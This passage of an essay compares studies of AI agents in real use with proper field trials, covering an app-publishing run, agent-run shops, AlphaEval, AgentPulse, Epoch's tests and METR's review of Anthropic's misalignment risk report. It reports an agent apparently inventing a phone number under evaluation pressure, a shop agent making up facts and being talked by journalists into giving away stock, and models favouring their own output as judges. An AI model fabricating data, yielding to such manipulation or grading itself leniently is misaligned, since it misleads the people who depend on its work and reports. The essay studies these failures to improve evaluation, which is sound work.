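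The argument holds for capability but, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, not for reliability. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Reporting only the best of many attempts is worse, because an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). They therefore recommend reporting, where possible, the success rate for a given budget or number of attempts.

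Runs are also hard to reproduce, partly because the internet changes and may later contain descriptions of the same task. Two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of different agents do, so these runs cannot be used to rank models. Judging the agents' work requires experts. The logs of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and nobody can be sure they have found everything important in them.

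An open-world evaluation and a field trial would also count human help differently. People stepped in five times while the agent was publishing the app. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules or a software crash, and only one to the agent, which had lost track of its login details. That is the right way to count when measuring what the agent can do. A field trial should count all five as part of the human work involved in using the agent, because each would interrupt somebody's day in a company.

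The team also told the agent that it was being evaluated and would be judged on avoidable requests for help. This matters little in a test of capability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. But Kapoor and colleagues suspect that the instruction may have encouraged the agent to invent a phone number instead of asking for one. Giving that instruction in a study that counts invented data would affect the result.

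Cost is only part of what prevents repeating the run. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of the $1,000 total, and the team thinks changes to the software around the model could cut that total by a factor of ten. Thirty runs might then cost $3,000, but they would also put 30 trivial apps in front of Apple's reviewers, who never agreed to take part. The team stopped its two rehearsals before submitting an app to avoid this.

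### An agent that runs a shop

One of the longest-running examples is a series of shops run by Anthropic's models. The series began in 2025, when Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs opened a small automated store in Anthropic's office. An agent nicknamed Claudius, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed the stock, set prices and dealt with customers for several weeks. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it lost a substantial amount of money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts.

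The second phase used newer models in several locations, and the business reached a weekly profit. Staff at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had been invited to attack the system, still talked the agent into giving away its stock. Andon Labs launched the third and latest phase in 2026. In it, a Claude-based agent called Luna has a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and has to make a profit. Its job includes hiring employees and designing the brand.

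Unlike benchmarks, the shops have real customers and real money, but nobody ran a similar shop without an agent as a baseline. The profit in the second phase could therefore reflect the agent's skill or just high demand for snacks in the office. Comparing the phases doesn't show which, because the models and the locations changed together. The organisers could have separated the effects of model and location by keeping the old model in half of the locations.

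The results also depend on who the customers are. A single figure for losses per 1,000 sales that combined ordinary office workers with journalists trying to break the system would not describe either group accurately. The journalists showed that a determined customer can manipulate the agent. To learn how often this happens in normal trading, the organisers would have to count attempts as well as successes.

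Luna's shop will be no better as a comparison, since it is one shop in one city. But over three years, observers could see whether employees stay and whether customers learn to exploit the agent, which a 12-week trial would not show. The employees also face more risk than most trial participants because their income depends on the agent's decisions.

### Turning companies' work into a benchmark

In AlphaEval, Lu and colleagues worked with seven companies to turn real production work into 94 tasks that others can repeat. The tasks cover fields including finance, health care, procurement and software. The researchers spent about a month with each company and usually revised its tasks three or four times.

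Much of that time went into finding out what the work was. One company asked for help "converting Word documents to JSON", a standard data format. After meetings, the job turned out to involve working out the phases of a clinical trial, extracting the rules that trigger each step, matching them to form fields and checking the result for contradictions. Lu and colleagues deliberately left such requests as vague as the companies had made them, because clarifying them would remove much of the difficulty. Keeping the requests vague addresses a weakness of the replay stage, where the descriptions of archived tasks are too tidy.

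Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 64.41 out of 100, the highest of 14 combinations of model and agent product. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better, but the 11-point gap is still a good reason to log the agent product's version as well as the model's.

Lu and colleagues validated the scoring with the companies, so a high score should mean work that the company would accept. They did not test whether agents with higher scores do better once customers have them. Some of the scoring treats past decisions as the correct answer. In one task, the agent picks 6 of 24 applicants for an internship, and its score depends on how well its choices match the people the company interviewed. If the company interviewed six, picking at random would score 25 out of 100 on average. An agent that found a good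 candidate the company overlooked would lose points.

Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the results on many tasks, sometimes including its own. Models can favour their own output, so some of its lead could come from this bias. Having people score a sample of the results without knowing which model produced them would show how much.

AlphaEval ran its agents in isolated containers, so they could not harm customers or annoy colleagues. It corresponds to the replay stage of a staged trial, carried out across several companies. It could help the invented company decide whether an agent is worth a trial, but it cannot replace the later stages.

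### Measuring deployed tools from the outside

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *AgentPulse*, took a cheaper route that needs no cooperation from any company. They collected 18 public signals about 50 agents and related tools, including benchmark scores, downloads, comments on social media and how recently the developers had updated the software. They combined these into one score:

score = 0.35 × benchmarks + 0.25 × adoption + 0.20 × sentiment + 0.20 × ecosystem health

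Gao and colleagues tested whether the score predicts anything outside itself. To avoid a circular test, they used only the benchmark and sentiment parts and compared them with signs of popularity that these parts don't contain. Across 35 agents with public code, the rank correlation (where 1 means identical rankings) was 0.52 with GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and 0.49 with the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers.

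This shows that the score moderately predicts attention from developers, but not that it predicts safe behaviour. An agent that deletes files could well prompt many questions on a help site. Downloads and user numbers are also poor measures of exposure, because they don't show how much work an agent does.

The score also depends on what suppliers make public. OpenAI's Codex had the second-highest result on a well-known coding benchmark, but its adoption score was zero because the researchers could find no public code, package or extension to count. Its overall score was 0.464. If it had matched the adoption score of Cline, a popular open-source agent, its overall score would have been 0.602, level with Claude Code at the top of the coding agents. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps reflect the limits of their measurements, not the quality of the agent.

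Public signals are still useful for choosing where to run a trial. A supplier or regulator could use them to find widely installed agents about which little else is known.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. The effort began in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three tasks, including moving an article from Google Docs to two websites, and judged that AI failed at all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version that followed, which uses tasks Epoch does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and holds the models to the standard Epoch sets for people. The October round gave 11 tasks to six models (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

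*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six recent models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Work can average 82% and still completely fail to meet the standard, because the percentage measures how much of the marking scheme a piece of work satisfies. A research article can have good charts, correct sources and clear prose and still miss the main finding, which was one of the weaknesses Hong saw. The percentage also does not show how much work is left, since correcting the last 18% might take ten minutes or mean starting again. In a field trial, the company would measure the total time until somebody accepts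 the work, including repairs, and compare it with the time taken without the agent.

Epoch's study is more realistic than most benchmarks because people who know the job set the tasks and grade the results. It is not a field trial, because the staff did not use the models in their daily routine. In daily use, they might have given a model only half of a task, or noticed a poor first draft and asked for another. The models' tendency to rely on first attempts would matter less if a person were there to object, though a busy person may not do so. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which supports the worry about using Claude to judge Claude in AlphaEval.

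If the October and November tasks are comparable, Anthropic's best result rose by 17 points in less than a month. A small set of tasks that people can grade by hand in days can keep up with that pace. A company could rerun the set with every new model while a slower trial measures the effects on its staff.

### Public programmes for testing AI in use

Companies and research groups choose what to study for their own reasons, so there is a case for public programmes with common methods. NIST, the US agency for measurement standards, announced one such programme, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), in 2024. It combines tests of the model, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and field testing, in which people use an application much as they normally would. The first round, ARIA 0.1, was a pilot with simple language model applications, so it tested the method more than it measured agents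 with wide permissions.

The work of FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University's Center for Responsible AI, includes helping organisations decide what to measure before a trial. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes that evaluators interview the people who will choose, use or be affected by a system and turn their worries into things that someone can observe. The evaluators list these in a short document, which also records which questions a laboratory test can answer and which require observation at work.

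One example is a railway that wants to use AI to screen job applicants. A manager asks whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and the evaluators turn this into a question about productivity. Staff ask whether the tool shifts liability onto them, which the evaluators turn into a question about accountability. The invented company might learn from the same process that its engineers worry more about being blamed for deletions than about the deletions themselves. It could then record who has to repair each loss as well as who caused it.

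This method resembles the planning arm of the FESTA V, but FESTA's planning includes performance indicators, while Holmes and colleagues leave the choice of metrics to a later stage. They use the railway as an illustration and report no measurements from it. The method therefore still needs testing, for instance to see whether trials that begin this way find harms that other trials miss.

### When the public cannot see all the evidence

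Even a trial that measures the right things can fail to convince people if the company that wants the agent also controls the evidence. METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report shows what an outside evaluator can add. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

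METR was much more critical of the evidence than of the conclusion. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some of its criticism rests on examples left out of the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Outside review partly corrected this, but readers now have to rely on METR's description of examples they cannot check, and METR depends on Anthropic for access. This is better than having no outside reviewer, but it would be better still if several evaluators assessed the same material separately.

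The FESTA Handbook calls for an evaluation that is independent and recognised as such, with an agreed minimum of transparency and shared results. It advises teams to avoid "confidential FOTs". Teams can still keep some matters confidential, but they should agree at the start which ones and how to protect them. They should also keep early results from the media, because participants who read them may change their behaviour. This reason for delaying publication no longer applies once the data are complete.

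The people running an agent trial could follow the same rule by agreeing beforehand which details they may withhold and which numbers they must publish. Suppose three of the agent's ten destructive actions in the invented trial involved confidential customer systems. The company can leave out the descriptions of those three and still report all ten. If it leaves out the cases themselves, the rate falls from 1.0 to 0.7 per 1,000 tasks, and the agent appears to have done better than the baseline of 0.8 when it did worse. An outside evaluator with access to all the logs could confirm the count without revealing the customers.

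### How the studies compare with a field trial

| Study | Stage | Baseline | Exposure | Logging | Selection | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Production and pilot use | None of its own | Not counted | Interviews and questionnaires | Developers whose agents reached users | Outside researchers, but developers describe their own agents |
| iPhone app (Kapoor and colleagues) | Live use, one run | None | One app | Full logs, published | One task, chosen to test a new capability | Outside researchers |
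| Shop experiment | Live use with monitoring | Earlier phases only | Weeks of trading in a few shops | Close observation of each agent | A few sites chosen by the organisers | Anthropic tests its own models with a partner |
| AlphaEval | Replay | Companies' standards and past decisions | 94 tasks | Full trajectories | Seven companies willing to share data | Researchers and partner companies |
| AgentPulse | Wide use, seen from outside | None | Downloads and installs, not tasks | Public signals | 50 publicly available tools | Needs no access from suppliers |
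| Epoch AI | Trial tasks outside daily work | Standard for employees | 11 tasks in the October round | Finished work, graded by hand | One organisation's work | Epoch sets and grades the tasks |
| METR's review | Review of existing evidence | None | None of its own | Includes material withheld from the public | One company's models | Outside evaluator that depends on the company for access |

None of these studies includes a comparison group doing the same work without the agent over the same period, and none reports a rate of harm per task. Of the studies described earlier, METR's trials with developers had a randomised baseline but measured time rather than harm, and Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covered millions of interactions but included nobody working without an agent.

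Most of the small numbers in these studies are due to cost. A month with each company, hand grading and a three-year lease are all expensive, and a baseline group would add people who work without the agent. Some of this will become cheaper as agents and automated judges improve. The baseline group will probably become more expensive, because a company gives up more by withholding a more useful agent from part of its staff.

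Other gaps exist because the researchers were asking a different question. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could publish an app at all, and a control group of human developers would not have helped them find out. Pan and colleagues asked how teams build agents, and Gao and colleagues asked what public data can add to benchmarks. It would be a mistake to quote these studies as evidence of how often agents cause harm, or to treat them as failed field trials.

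Secrecy also limits these studies, and is harder to justify. Pan and colleagues had to anonymize every case, so nobody else can check what the teams told them. Companies hesitated to share their criteria with AlphaEval because competitors could learn from them, and AgentPulse captures almost nothing about closed products. Yet a supplier already needs to count the tasks its agent attempts and the destructive actions it takes to know whether the agent is getting safer. It could publish those counts, and its definition of a destructive action, without revealing customer names or code.
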